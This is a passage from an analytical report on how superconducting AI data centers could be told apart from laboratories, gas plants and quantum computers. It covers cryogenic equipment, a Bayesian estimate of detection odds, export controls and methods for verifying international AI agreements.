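Conventional data centers may soon use liquid nitrogen too. VEIR, a company near Boston, makes cables from superconducting tape that runs inside a pipe of liquid nitrogen at about −196 °C. It raised $110 million in October 2026 (Jendrischik, 2026, *Veir bringt Supraleiterkabel in KI-Rechenzentren*). The cables would replace copper between a data center's grid connection and its server racks. VEIR claims that they carry up to ten times as much power as copper and that the cable route takes up less than a twentieth of the space. In November 2025, the company sent 3 megawatts through a single low-voltage cable in a mock data center. It has not yet made a commercial installation or named any customers.

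VEIR's system keeps its pipe cold by letting some of the nitrogen evaporate, which is meant to avoid the need for expensive compressors. A site that vented the vapor would have to buy nitrogen to replace it. Most of the evaporation would probably occur at the ends of the cable, where copper leads bring in current from room temperature. Each lead typically lets in at least 45 watts of heat per thousand amperes. A 3-megawatt direct-current cable at 800 volts, the system's highest voltage, carries 3,750 amperes, so its four leads would let in about 675 watts. If a 1-gigawatt site delivered all its power through 333 such cables, heat from the leads would boil off nearly 100 tonnes of nitrogen a day, or about five truckloads. Cooling the leads with the cold vapor would reduce this amount, and heat leaking in along the pipes would increase it.

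A conventional site that used these superconducting cables throughout would therefore receive and store more nitrogen than a small superconducting site. The number of such sites is likely to grow slowly. Kearney reports for Reuters that Microsoft is investing in VEIR, but that high costs and manufacturing limits have restricted the use of superconducting cables for decades.

Similar cables could also bring power to the site. Uptime Institute (2025), a data center advisory organization, considers superconducting links most economical at distances of 1 to 50 kilometers, where data center grid connections are most likely to have problems. These links circulate liquid nitrogen under pressure, so a cooling station might stand next to the data center's substation. In a satellite image, the station could look like part of a nitrogen refrigerator for computer memory.

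Cooling chips with liquid nitrogen is further off. SlashGear's *Why Don't More Data Centers Use Liquid Nitrogen For Cooling?* reports that data centers don't use it, mainly because of cost, although the Utah company Reflect Scientific announced in September that its system was ready for AI sites. The article also suggests liquid nitrogen as emergency cooling, in which case a site would have a tank it rarely used. ServerNews' *AirTrunk и Emergence Quantum изучат криогенное охлаждение в ЦОД* reports that the data center operator AirTrunk has agreed to study cryogenic cooling with the Australian research company Emergence Quantum. They hope to make ordinary silicon chips faster and more efficient, and Emergence Quantum expects the same kind of cooling to be used for superconducting logic later.

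Commercial data centers are also beginning to adopt cooling to helium temperatures, though only for small machines. Equinix (2026) plans to host an eight-qubit computer from Diraq at one of its Sydney data centers, with all the cryogenic cooling inside the system. Like the quantum computer near Munich, it would leave the outside of the building unchanged, but would give a data center an ordinary reason to buy packaged coolers.

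Nitrogen tanks would lose the most value as a sign of superconducting computing if conventional data centers adopted superconducting power cables, such as VEIR's, or silicon chips cooled to 77 K. Neither needs helium, so neither would add large screw compressors, 4 K cold boxes or a yard of helium tanks to a conventional site. Analysts should give those features more weight than nitrogen tanks, especially if superconducting cables become common.

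### Finding a site and recognizing it

A conventional gigawatt site is much easier to find than its superconducting equivalent. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) explains that large data centers' massive chillers are hard to hide. The superconducting site would have 1% to 4% of the cooling capacity, would need fewer permits and could connect to a much smaller power line.

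A conventional site is also usually easier to identify once found. Its combination of coolers, generators and a substation marks it as a data center, and the amount of cooling suggests whether it runs AI. There are exceptions, such as Amazon's standard design, which has no obvious external cooling fans even though one building can hold tens of thousands of AI chips. A small superconducting site would look like an ordinary building, and a medium one with its helium tanks indoors could easily pass for a factory.

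A large superconducting site with outdoor tanks would stand out more than a conventional data center, because far fewer places have dozens of large helium compressors than have rows of chillers. An analyst who recognized the equipment would have few explanations to consider. But the tanks and compressors would show only that the site has a cryoplant, and a physics laboratory can have the same equipment. Rows of backup generators and a large new fiber connection beside the cryoplant would make computing more likely, since a laboratory has less reason to keep everything running through a power cut.

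## Comparison with laboratories, gas plants and quantum computers

Laboratories and gas companies have run large helium refrigerators for decades, so AI should not be an analyst's first explanation for one. Most large cryogenic installations are at national laboratories (Procunier, *Cold Power*, 2026). Linde Engineering (2025) claims to have installed more than 500 cryogenic plants, with uses in chipmaking, medical imaging, particle physics and fusion research. For most of these uses, the rest of the site reveals the purpose. Quantum computers are harder to distinguish from superconducting AI computers because some need helium at about the same temperature and could occupy the same kind of building.

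### Accelerators and fusion machines

Accelerators have to be long. The LCLS-II machine at SLAC extends 700 meters, and the LHC's refrigerators stand at intervals around a 27-kilometer ring. Even an underground accelerator has access shafts, excavated rock and surface buildings along its route. A computer site would have none of these, and its cold boxes would stand next to an ordinary hall.

A fusion machine is more compact, but it needs a tall reactor building with thick concrete walls and a large electrical yard. Many fusion machines run in pulses, so a utility would see sharp swings in demand on top of the steady load of the compressors.

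Accelerators and most large fusion machines also depend on public money, so tenders, budget documents and conference papers appear years before a plant starts. CERN and ITER have published the dimensions of individual helium tanks. Private companies now build fusion machines too, so public funding is becoming a less reliable sign. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, for example, is building one near Boston with magnets that run at about 20 K.

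Test halls are easier to confuse with a small computer site because they need no long tunnel. One test hall at Fermilab has a plant that supplies helium at 40, 5 and 2 K with up to 500 watts of cooling, according to the SQMS Center, Fermilab's quantum research center. Staff use the hall to test accelerator sections, including some for LCLS-II. A private hall with the same equipment would be hard to identify from the road.

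### Gas plants and chip factories

A helium liquefier has the same compressors, cold boxes and tanks as a superconducting computer's cryoplant, but it normally stands beside a natural gas processing plant, because helium comes out of the ground with the gas. Containers also arrive at a liquefier empty and leave full, the reverse of the pattern at a computer.

There can't be many large helium liquefiers, because world helium production averages only about 1 kilogram a second. Liquefying all of it would take about 127 kilowatts of cooling at 4.5 K, based on CERN's figure of 125 watts for each gram liquefied per second. That is less than the LHC's capacity and would require at most about a dozen 10-kilowatt plants.

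Hydrogen liquefiers operate near 20 K, and some use helium as the refrigerant, so they can have helium compressors and gas tanks too. A plant that makes 30 tonnes of liquid hydrogen a day needs at least 12 megawatts, slightly more power than the medium reference case. But hydrogen burns easily, so the operator must leave wide gaps between the tanks and other buildings and usually installs a flare or a tall vent. The plant also needs a nearby source of hydrogen, such as a reformer that makes it from natural gas.

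Air-separation plants are far more common. They cool air until it liquefies and then distill it into oxygen, nitrogen and argon. Distillation needs height, so the cold box is often a tower 30 to 60 meters tall. Helium cold boxes don't need to be tall, and even ITER's cold-box hall is only 20 meters high. An analyst could tell the two apart by the length of their shadows. A superconducting site that made its own nitrogen might also have a small tower, so a tower doesn't rule out a helium plant next to it.

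Chip factories buy a lot of helium but mostly use it as a gas, for example to carry heat away from silicon wafers. Their gas yards contain nitrogen towers, liquid tanks and helium trailers, but normally no large refrigerator that cools helium to 4 K. Very long cleanroom buildings, rooftop exhaust scrubbers and a large wastewater plant make a chip factory easy to recognize. It is also a good place to hide a superconducting computer, since a few more tanks would not stand out.

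### Qubits near 0.01 K

Many quantum computers, including those of IBM and Google, store information in superconducting circuits that work only at about 0.01 K. Ordinary helium refrigerators can't get that cold, so operators use dilution refrigerators, which rely on a mixture of common helium-4 and the rare isotope helium-3.

Below about 0.87 K, the liquid mixture separates into two layers. The upper layer is nearly pure helium-3, while the lower one is mostly helium-4 with about 6 percent helium-3 dissolved in it. Pumps draw helium-3 out of the lower layer, and atoms from the upper layer cross the boundary to replace it. The crossing absorbs heat, much as evaporation does. The pumps then return the helium-3 to the cold end, so the loop is closed. For a well-built machine, the cooling power in watts is roughly

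84 × (helium-3 flow in moles per second) × (temperature in kelvin)²

In a dilution refrigerator, a helium-3 flow of a thousandth of a mole per second provides 34 microwatts of cooling at 0.02 K. *Integration and Resource Estimation of Cryoelectronics for Superconducting Fault-Tolerant Quantum Computers* lists 30 microwatts for a standard Bluefors model, 90 for its larger KIDE platform and a target of 300 for Fermilab's Colossus. imec's projected AI stack would give off 1 kilowatt of heat, about as much as three million Colossus machines could remove at 0.02 K. Superconducting AI chips run at about 4 K, so they don't need a dilution refrigerator.

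Helium-3 purchases could help an investigator identify a quantum computer. Helium-3 makes up about a millionth of natural helium or less, so suppliers get it mainly from the decay of tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen made for nuclear weapons. They sell it by the liter of gas to a few customers, who use it for low-temperature physics, neutron detectors and some medical imaging. A company that bought enough for dozens of dilution refrigerators would almost certainly be building a quantum computer.

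A site that uses helium-3 can still need a large 4 K plant, because a dilution refrigerator has to start from a temperature of a few kelvin, and the wiring and control electronics also release heat at that level. The same review describes a machine of about 900,000 qubits, enough to break a widely used form of encryption, divided among 90 refrigerators. If each needed the 200 watts that Colossus provides near 4 K, the total would be 18 kilowatts, the capacity of one LHC refrigerator. The control electronics alone could give off about 21 kilowatts if every qubit were active at once, based on the 23 milliwatts per qubit measured in one experiment with ordinary silicon control chips. This is the same as the medium case at 500 W/W.

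According to the estimates in the review, control chips made of superconducting digital logic would give off 1 to 50 watts of heat for a whole quantum computer. So a quantum company might order the same kind of chip as an AI company but would need far less cooling.

### Photonic machines run as warm as AI chips

Some quantum computers use particles of light, or photons, as qubits. Heat does not disturb the photons much, but the detectors that read them must be cold. *Optical Quantum Computing* (2026), a review, describes the best type of detector, a very thin superconducting wire that carries just under its critical current. When the wire absorbs a photon, a small spot warms up and loses its superconductivity, which produces a voltage pulse. Photons get lost between chips, so designers want to put the detectors on the same chip as the optical circuits, which requires cooling the whole chip.

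PsiQuantum is building photonic quantum computers that do not need dilution refrigerators, which use helium-3. Its Brisbane machine is to run its qubits at 4 K. A lack of helium-3 purchases would therefore not show whether a site does AI or quantum computing.

Cooling equipment may still distinguish quantum computers from superconducting AI computers. *Quantum Computer Test Facility at SLAC using existing Cryogenic Infrastructure* (Shrishrimal, Pflueckhahn and colleagues, 2025) reports that PsiQuantum's tests at SLAC use helium at 2.4 K. Helium boils at that temperature only below about a tenth of atmospheric pressure, so the plant needs vacuum pumps or special cold compressors to keep the pressure that low. Superconducting logic at 4 to 4.5 K doesn't need them. If production quantum computers also ran near 2 K, those compressors would be evidence against AI computing, but an outsider could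 learn of them only from suppliers or someone who had been inside.

### Quantum cryoplants ordered or planned by the end of 2026

PsiQuantum first used cooling from SLAC's two LCLS-II plants, which each provide 4 kilowatts at 2 K. Its agreement with SLAC lets it draw 100 to 300 watts at 2.4 K. The company had a working test facility within a year, and Shrishrimal and colleagues estimate that it would have needed more than two years without this arrangement.

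The connection added little that an outsider could see. *Quantum computer cryogenic cooling system* (Roveta, 2025) describes about 70 meters of insulated pipe that carries liquid nitrogen and helium, a box of valves, and an outdoor heater that warms the returning helium without fans. A developer of superconducting AI chips could make the same arrangement. Removing 300 watts of heat at 2.4 K takes the same ideal work as removing about 570 watts at 4.5 K. At imec's projected heat output, that much cooling could support about 11 exaFLOPS, the peak performance of about 11,000 H100s. This would take less than 2 percent of SLAC's capacity, and the plant would look the same in satellite images.

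PsiQuantum has since ordered its own plants. Cook County, which includes Chicago, reports that the company's site there will have a "Cryoplant A" from Linde, ordered in November 2024 with an 18-month delivery schedule, and that more plants will follow. The state gave $99 million toward the cryogenic equipment and the county gave $20 million. Gadlin's *Quantum Campus Rises Near Illinois Quantum and Microelectronics Park* puts the cost of the plant at $200 million. The second order, announced in May 2025, is for a plant in Brisbane. InnovationAus' *PsiQuantum inks deal for ‘critical’ local cooling tech* reports that Linde will build and test it overseas and install it later this decade, although the site has had trouble getting planning approval.

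| Site | Cooling power | Status |
|---|---|---|
| PsiQuantum at SLAC | 100–300 W at 2.4 K, from plants with 36 kW at 4.5 K | Running by 2025 |
| Fermilab, Colossus | 200 W near 4 K and 300 µW at 0.02 K | Development platform |
| Fermilab, quantum data center plant | No public figure | In development |
| PsiQuantum, Chicago | No public figure | Ordered in 2024, first construction phase due in 2027 |
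| PsiQuantum, Brisbane | No public figure, "4 Kelvin range" | Ordered by May 2025 |

The Chicago budget suggests a plant above 10 kilowatts. An 18-kilowatt refrigerator costs about $25 million in today's money by Green's price formula, excluding tanks, pipes and a building. The two grants total almost five times that, but they also pay for design and installation and may cover more than one plant, so they don't establish the plant's size.

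### One campus, two descriptions

The Chicago site, the Illinois Quantum and Microelectronics Park, shows how easily people confuse quantum computing campuses with data centers. Its managers insist that it is not a data center and will not contain one (IQMP's *Setting the Record Straight*), but in November 2026 Planetizen's *Illinois considers spending $1 billion in taxpayer money on data center* still called it a quantum computing campus and data center.

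The campus's electricity demand doesn't help distinguish it from an AI data center. Exelon's *Powering the Future* puts the whole campus at about 350 megawatts, with up to 100 available early. In CBS News' *New quantum computing facility in South Chicago expected to have economic impact*, the park's chief executive, Harley Johnson, said it would use much less power than the largest data centers. That is true compared with gigawatt sites, but 350 megawatts is still more than most AI data centers use. Applying analysts' conversion for conventional sites would give about 310,000 H100-equivalents for a campus that may have few AI chips. One LHC refrigerator draws 4 megawatts, so refrigeration can account for only a small part of the total unless the plants are huge.

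An ordinary AI data center may also be built on a neighboring parcel. Chicago Crusader's *Poison, Displacement and Surveillance* reports that Related Digital, a subsidiary of the land's main developer, plans a large commercial data center there, though the developer did not answer the newspaper's questions. If both are built, a satellite image would show helium tanks and compressor halls close to computer halls, generators and a large substation, a combination that would otherwise suggest a superconducting AI site.

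Other differences between quantum and AI sites are hard to observe. PsiQuantum plans to put tens of thousands of chips in cabinets linked by optical fiber, much as an AI operator would. Its test site uses liquid nitrogen, so a nitrogen tank doesn't distinguish the two. Neither does the ratio of cooling power at higher temperatures to cooling power near 4 K. Colossus has 45 times as much at 40 to 80 K as near 4 K, and imec's stack might need 10 to 100 times as much at 77 K, depending on how much heat its memory gives off.

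Permits for fiber-optic cables may be the best public clue for distinguishing a superconducting AI facility from a quantum computer. A quantum computer mostly receives small problems and returns short answers, so it needs far less network capacity than an AI service with many users.

### How many large plants exist

Nobody seems to have published a worldwide list of helium plants above 10 kilowatts at 4.5 K. CERN, ITER and SLAC account for 15 refrigerators of that size: eight at the LHC, two that CERN is adding, three at ITER and two at LCLS-II. They are at nine locations, seven of them around the LHC.

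Accelerators at Brookhaven, Jefferson Lab, Michigan State University, FAIR in Germany and a new X-ray laser in Shanghai also have or are getting plants of roughly this class. Allowing for a few more, a reasonable guess is six to ten further laboratory sites. With PsiQuantum's two sites and up to a dozen helium liquefiers, the total is between 17 and 33. The calculation below uses 30, near the top of that range, and includes plants still under construction.

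### What finding one more plant would prove

Suppose an analyst searches satellite images of industrial sites and recognizes a large helium plant at one of them. Bayes' rule tells the analyst how far to raise the probability that the site is a superconducting AI data center:

new odds = old odds × (chance of seeing a plant if it is an AI site ÷ chance of seeing one if it is not)

Only the count of 30 has any evidence behind it, and even that is partly a guess.

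| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Sites searched | 10,000 | Assumed |
| Expected number of superconducting AI sites with a large plant | 0.1 | Assumed: a 10 percent chance that one exists |
| Other sites with a large plant | 30 | Partly counted, partly estimated |
| Chance of recognizing the plant at an AI site | 50% | Assumed, because the operator may hide the tanks |
| Chance of recognizing it elsewhere | 90% | Assumed |
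| AI sites with no public explanation for the plant | 80% | Assumed |
| Other sites with no public explanation | 5% | Assumed |

Before a plant is seen at a site, the chance that the site is a superconducting AI data center is 0.1 ÷ 10,000, or 1 in 100,000. The chance of seeing a plant is 50 percent at such a data center and 30 × 0.9 ÷ 10,000, or 0.27 percent, at any other site. Seeing one therefore multiplies the odds by about 185, which raises them to only about 1 in 540.

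The analyst would then check whether a laboratory, gas company or quantum company had announced the plant. If nobody had, the odds would rise by another factor of 16 (80 percent divided by 5 percent), bringing the probability to about 3 percent, which is high enough to justify a closer look but far too low to support an accusation.

These figures would fall if quantum cryoplants became common. Private companies can be more secretive than laboratories. If there were 30 more quantum cryoplants and 20 percent of them had no public explanation, the probability that an unexplained plant serves superconducting AI would fall from 3 percent to 0.6 percent. If the new plants were as open as laboratories, it would fall only to 1.5 percent. The table also covers the case in which superconducting AI succeeds and the expected number of such sites rises from 0.1 to 5.

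| Scenario | Probability after finding a plant | Probability if it also has no public explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2026 | 0.2% | 3% |
| 30 more quantum sites | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| 5 superconducting AI sites | 8% | 60% |
| Both | 4% | 23% |

The expected number of AI sites affects the estimates most, and it is the input with the least evidence. While the resulting probability is small, it is almost proportional to this number. If the chance that such a site exists were 1 percent instead of 10, every figure for late 2026 would be about ten times lower. The number of sites searched makes almost no difference, because a larger search lowers the starting odds and makes a discovery stronger evidence by the same factor.

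The calculation also assumes that the analyst never mistakes another kind of plant for a helium plant. If the analyst misidentified one ordinary site in a thousand, there would be ten false alarms, and the probability after a first sighting would fall from 1 in 540 to about 1 in 740.

Smaller plants are weaker evidence because many more sites have them. If the analyst counted plants of any size and there were 500 of them, about the number Linde alone has installed, the chance after a first sighting would be 1 in 9,000. But a small superconducting site is likely to be built before a large one, so the expected number of AI sites should be higher for small plants, which would offset part of the difference.

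## Equipment orders, export controls and inspection

An operator has to order a large helium refrigerator well over a year before it can cool anything, and few companies can supply one. If anyone outside the sale learned of the order, it could therefore reveal a superconducting AI site before a satellite image or a helium delivery does.

### From contract to cold helium

Linde and Air Liquide made the LHC's main refrigerators. Linde also has the orders for PsiQuantum's plants. Air Liquide built ITER's, and that purchase has the fullest public record. *EUR 83 million contract signed for Liquid Helium Plant* (Griffith, 2012) reports that ITER and Air Liquide signed the contract on December 11, 2012. It covered the design, manufacture, installation and commissioning of three helium refrigerators, at about €1.1 million per kilowatt of cooling at 4.5 K. At that rate, the refrigerators would cost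 €22–50 million for the medium reference case and €90–200 million for the large case, in 2012 prices.

Besides the contract for the helium refrigerators, ITER describes a second, worth €65 million, for two nitrogen refrigerators and auxiliary equipment. A later order for 19 cryogenic lines brought Air Liquide's total to about €250 million, according to Bailey, in *Air Liquide to design cryogenic system for experimental fusion-reactor project*. The lines therefore cost around €100 million, more than the helium refrigerators. A computer next to its cold boxes would need very little of that piping.

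Griffith gives 2018 as the planned completion date, about six years after the signing, but Air Liquide commissioned the helium and nitrogen plants in 2025 and 2026 (Air Liquide, 2026). Most of the delay probably came from ITER, which ran years behind schedule and had no magnets ready to cool in 2018. Commercial orders can move faster. PsiQuantum's Chicago plant had an 18-month delivery schedule, excluding installation and testing. Two to six years from order to operation is a reasonable estimate for a plant of this size.

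Jefferson Lab handled all the purchases for LCLS-II's two cryogenic plants and ordered the complex subassemblies with long delivery times early to protect the schedule, according to its *Cryogenics Plant*. The laboratory gives no prices or order dates there, but it claims that its refrigeration cycles are up to 30 percent more efficient than those available from industry. A buyer with that much expertise can design its own plant and order the parts separately, so no single supplier has to know what the plant will cool.

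### Who learns of an order

Public laboratories usually reveal a purchase before they choose a supplier, so anyone who reads tender notices can find their cryogenic projects. Oak Ridge National Laboratory, in Tennessee, advertised for a new helium refrigeration system at one of its research reactors. The notice lists what the supplier must replace, including the refrigerator, the compressor and the oil removal system, and what will stay, including the helium storage vessel. STFC, a British public body that runs large research facilities, published the specification for a liquid hydrogen system that a helium refrigerator will cool.

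The buyer and supplier decide whether and when to announce a signed contract. ITER announced its first within ten days of signing. Air Liquide (2014) announced the second on May 22, 2014, nearly five months or more after signing if Bailey is right to date the contract to 2013. A private buyer need not announce anything. Details of PsiQuantum's Chicago order are public partly because Cook County helped pay for it.

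An unannounced order would be invisible in the maker's accounts. Air Liquide's €83 million ITER contract equaled 0.6 percent of its 2011 revenue of €14.5 billion, and the company did the work over many years.

The cryogenic equipment maker's sales staff and engineers get the earliest and most detailed information about an order, because they can't quote a price without knowing the heat load at each temperature. For ITER, the specification included loads that swing between 40 and 110 kilowatts as the reactor operates. A superconducting computer would have a much steadier load and no quench tanks, and it would probably need a lot of cooling at 77 K. An experienced engineer might recognize that combination as unusual even if the buyer never mentioned AI. But a confidentiality agreement would normally cover the specification, and a photonic quantum computer could need something similar.

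Suppliers of compressors and vessels hear of an order for a cryogenic plant months after the plant's maker does, and they know only about their own part. Hauliers and local officials learn of it when the large vessels travel by road, often a year or more before the plant starts operating. Customs officers see the equipment only if it crosses a border, and they have little reason to examine it unless it needs an export license.

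### What export controls cover

US controls on cryogenic coolers reach some 4 K machines but leave out the largest. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (2024), a rule that the US export-control agency put into effect on September 6, 2024, added an entry for cryogenic cooling, numbered 3A904. It has two parts:

- systems that provide at least 600 microwatts of cooling at or below 0.1 K for more than 48 hours;
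- two-stage pulse tube coolers that can hold a temperature below 4 K and remove at least 1.5 watts at or below 4.2 K.

The bureau wrote the entry with large quantum computers in mind. The 0.1 K part applies to their dilution refrigerators, but the pulse tube part also covers coolers that a small superconducting AI machine could use. Bluefors' 5-watt PT450 and 2.7-watt PT425 are above the 1.5-watt limit, and the 0.5-watt PT405 is below it.

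The entry does not list Gifford-McMahon coolers, although the largest of them removes 2 watts, or the turbine refrigerators that cool accelerators. Under this entry, an exporter would therefore need a license for a 1.5-watt pulse tube but not for an LHC refrigerator with 12,000 times the cooling power.

The rule requires a license to export the coolers it covers to any destination. Officials presume approval for a group of close partners and denial for countries such as China and Russia, and decide the remaining cases one by one. Exporters can use an exception for countries with matching controls. When the rule came out, the exception covered Italy and the United Kingdom in general and six other countries for certain items, according to Mondaq's *BIS Adopts Additional Controls On Quantum, Semiconductor And Additive Manufacturing Technologies*.

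The European Union has copied both thresholds into a new entry, 3A504, according to the slides *EU Export Controls regulatory updates*. The updated list took effect on November 15, 2025 (University of Liège, *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025*). Britain's 2024 amendments had already added cryogenic cooling systems and their components to its national list (Hogan Lovells, *New export controls*).

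An older nuclear control fits large refrigerators much better. The Department of Energy's *Cooling Equipment*, a US guide to recognizing export-controlled property, explains entry 1B231. The entry covers tritium plants' hydrogen or helium refrigeration units that can cool to 23 K or below and remove more than 150 watts of heat. A central refrigerator for any of the three reference cases would meet both thresholds and would fall outside the entry only because it did not serve a tritium plant.

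The guide also lists the equipment to look for around such a unit: a compression station, an oil removal unit, liquid storage tanks, pure gas storage, distribution lines with a valve box, and gas analyzers. A superconducting computer's cryoplant would need most of these, so an inspector could use the same list for it.

### Controls on the chips

US export rules cover superconducting chips more firmly than the machines that cool them. Entry 3A001.d includes digital circuits with superconducting gates if each gate's delay multiplied by its power is less than 10⁻¹⁴ joules. An imec junction gives off about 2×10⁻²⁰ joules when it switches, so even a gate with dozens of junctions would be thousands of times below that limit.

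Paragraph 3A001.z of the same entry applies to any listed device that also reaches the performance limits for controlled AI chips. Each processor in imec's modeled stack would deliver about 3 petaFLOPS, three times as much as an H100, which already exceeds those limits. A superconducting AI processor this fast would therefore count as a controlled AI chip if it were subject to US law, however little electricity it used.

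The classification became more important on November 19, 2026, when a US rule on remote access to computing took effect. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), exporters now need a license if they know the chips are going to a data center that gives certain companies access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance. These companies have their headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau, China or another listed country. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) lists the ".z" paragraphs among the items the rule covers.

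Total processing performance is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 H100s. One imec stack of 20 exaFLOPS would score 320 million, or 27 times the limit, with a cold load of 1 kilowatt.

The rule also requires exporters to keep records of how a foreign data center checks its customers, and the center needs authorization if it later begins to serve a restricted company. These records measure a site by its chips, so refrigeration doesn't distort them as it does estimates based on electricity. But they exist only for hardware under US jurisdiction, and the rule adds nothing about coolers. A government that made its own superconducting chips would leave no such records.

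### Ten ways to verify an AI agreement

No treaty limits AI computing today, but researchers have studied how states could check compliance with one. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten methods for detecting unauthorized data centers or training runs. Five need no permission from the suspected state, three require it to give inspectors access, and two rely on features built into chips. The table matches cryogenic signs to each method.

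| Method | Cryogenic signs it could use | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Remote sensing | Helium and nitrogen tanks, outdoor cold boxes, compressor halls, warm cooling towers | Small sites show little, and other plants look alike |
| Whistleblowers | Knowledge of staff at the site, the refrigerator maker or the gas supplier | Few people know the purpose |
| Energy monitoring | Steady compressor load, slow recovery after a power cut | Electricity no longer indicates computing |
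| Customs data | Imported cold boxes, compressors, controlled pulse tubes and helium | Domestic goods cross no border |
| Financial intelligence | Payments of tens of millions of euros to refrigerator makers | Laboratories make them too |
| Data center inspections | Refrigerator capacity, helium flow, number of cold processors | Needs the state's consent |
| Chip factory inspections | Production of superconducting wires and junctions | Ordinary factories can make them |
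| AI developer inspections | Cooling records compared with training records | Developer may rent computing elsewhere |
| Chip location tracking | None, but could locate the cold processors | Needs agreement from chip makers |
| Chip-based reporting | None, but could report how the processors work together | Needs agreement from chip makers |

Wasil and colleagues argue that several imperfect methods can work together because one catches what another misses. That argument is weaker for superconducting sites because infrared imaging and energy monitoring both depend on a site's electricity use, so superconducting chips would make both less effective. Purchase and shipping records don't depend on electricity use, so they matter more for a superconducting site than for a conventional one.

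Ground measurements of noise, vibration or leaked helium don't fit neatly under any of the ten methods Wasil and colleagues list, because they define remote sensing as relying on satellites and aircraft. The nearest precedent for helium sampling is the network that monitors nuclear tests, which samples air for radioactive xenon. But radioactive xenon has few sources besides nuclear explosions, while helium also enters the air when natural gas is burned.

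For inspections of factories that make advanced conventional chips, Wasil and colleagues point to extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. Older machines can print imec's superconducting wires, which are 50 nanometers wide, so an inspector of a superconducting chip factory would have to look instead for layers of niobium compounds and for the steps that form the junctions.

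Chip-based methods have one advantage for superconducting hardware. Wasil and colleagues warn that many AI chips without tracking features are already in use. No superconducting AI processors are on the market yet, so their few developers could in principle include such features from the start.

Inspectors inside a data center could use the refrigeration plant's meters to estimate how much heat the computers give off. If 1 kilogram of helium boiled each second, the computers would be giving off about 20 kilowatts. This would correspond to 400 exaFLOPS if the chips were as efficient as imec projects, but they might give off ten times more heat for the same computation, so inspectors would still need to test or count the processors.

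The meter reading would reveal nothing about the AI model or its data, so an operator might accept it more easily. Inspectors could also seal the meter and read its log on later visits, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses seals to detect tampering with nuclear material. The log could show when the machines ran and how hard, but not whether they were training AI or doing other work.

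All ten methods together would still miss some sites. Small machines have few external signs, a computer that shares a laboratory's cryoplant may add no new ones, and an inspector can't enter a site without permission.

### Reporting refrigerators as states report nuclear equipment

States could also report large 4 K refrigerators to an international body, on the model of the Additional Protocol, which many states have added to their nuclear safeguards. Under the protocol, each government must report its exports of listed nuclear equipment to the IAEA every quarter, with the quantity, destination and date. The agency can ask the importing state to confirm the exports. Governments also report each year on companies that make certain sensitive items, such as uranium centrifuge rotors.

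A register of refrigerators could work in much the same way. A maker would tell its government who had bought a plant, where it would stand and how much heat it could remove at each temperature, and the government would pass this on. The paperwork would be light, since there are two dominant makers and perhaps 30 sites that have or are getting plants above 10 kilowatts. Reports filed when a plant is ordered would also give inspectors at least a year and a half's notice before it ran.

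Complete plants may be the only equipment with few makers, since a buyer can purchase the parts separately, as Jefferson Lab did for LCLS-II. Nuclear export control lists address this by naming important components as well as whole machines. A refrigerator list could also name large cold boxes and helium turbines, but this would mean more reports.

A more serious objection is that nearly every report would concern legitimate equipment for a laboratory, a gas company or a quantum computer. The IAEA asks for reports on equipment made especially for nuclear work, whereas a helium refrigerator can cool almost anything. Even refrigerators for tritium plants are on the separate list of dual-use goods, which governments license but don't routinely report to the IAEA. A company might also object that a report on its cooling capacity would let competitors work out the size of its next machine.

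Supporters could answer that laboratories already publish most of this information and that the receiving body could keep companies' reports confidential. The register would be useful because it would explain the ordinary plants. An earlier estimate gave a 3 percent chance that an unexplained large plant serves superconducting AI, assuming that 5 percent of other plants have no public explanation. If reporting cut that share to 1 percent and AI sites stayed equally secretive, the chance would rise to about 13 percent. Inspectors would have fewer plants to visit, and each visit would be easier to justify. If they could make 18 visits a year, as the New START nuclear treaty allowed each side, they could visit all 30 sites in under two years.

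A system that tracks only exports can miss equipment made and used in the same country. Air Liquide, a French company, built its largest refrigerators for ITER's site in France, so a register of exports alone might not have included them. Including domestic sales would close this gap if governments reported honestly, but a government could omit a plant it wanted to hide. A country whose own industry can build such plants, as China's may be able to, would not need a foreign supplier who might report the sale.

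The register would still help after satellites, informants or purchase records revealed an undeclared plant. A state that had agreed to declare every refrigerator above a certain size would be in violation whatever the plant cooled, so inspectors would not have to prove that it was used for AI before asking for access. This is the best argument for a register, but it applies only to states that join, and only once the plant has been found by other means.

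The reporting threshold would determine how much computing could go unreported. The table assumes one refrigerator just below each threshold and gives computing capacity as the number of H100s with the same peak performance.

| Threshold at 4.5 K | Possible computing at imec's projected heat | If chips give off ten times more heat | Existing sites to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 kW | 200,000 H100s | 20,000 H100s | About 30 |
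| 1 kW | 20,000 H100s | 2,000 H100s | Between 30 and several hundred |
| 150 W | 3,000 H100s | 300 H100s | Probably hundreds |

A 10-kilowatt threshold would be easy to administer but could miss a machine as powerful as a large AI data center. A 150-watt threshold, like the one in the tritium entry, would catch nearly every superconducting machine of concern but also many university liquefiers. One kilowatt looks like a sensible compromise if the rule adds up the capacity of all the refrigerators at a site, so that several smaller ones can't form a large unreported plant. The rule would still not cover packaged coolers, although exporters already need licenses for the larger pulse tubes.

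It may be too early for a treaty on equipment that no AI data center uses yet. Governments could begin by asking Linde and Air Liquide for a confidential list of every helium plant above 1 kilowatt that they have delivered. This would require no new equipment or inspections, and it would give a much better count than the rough figure of 30 sites.
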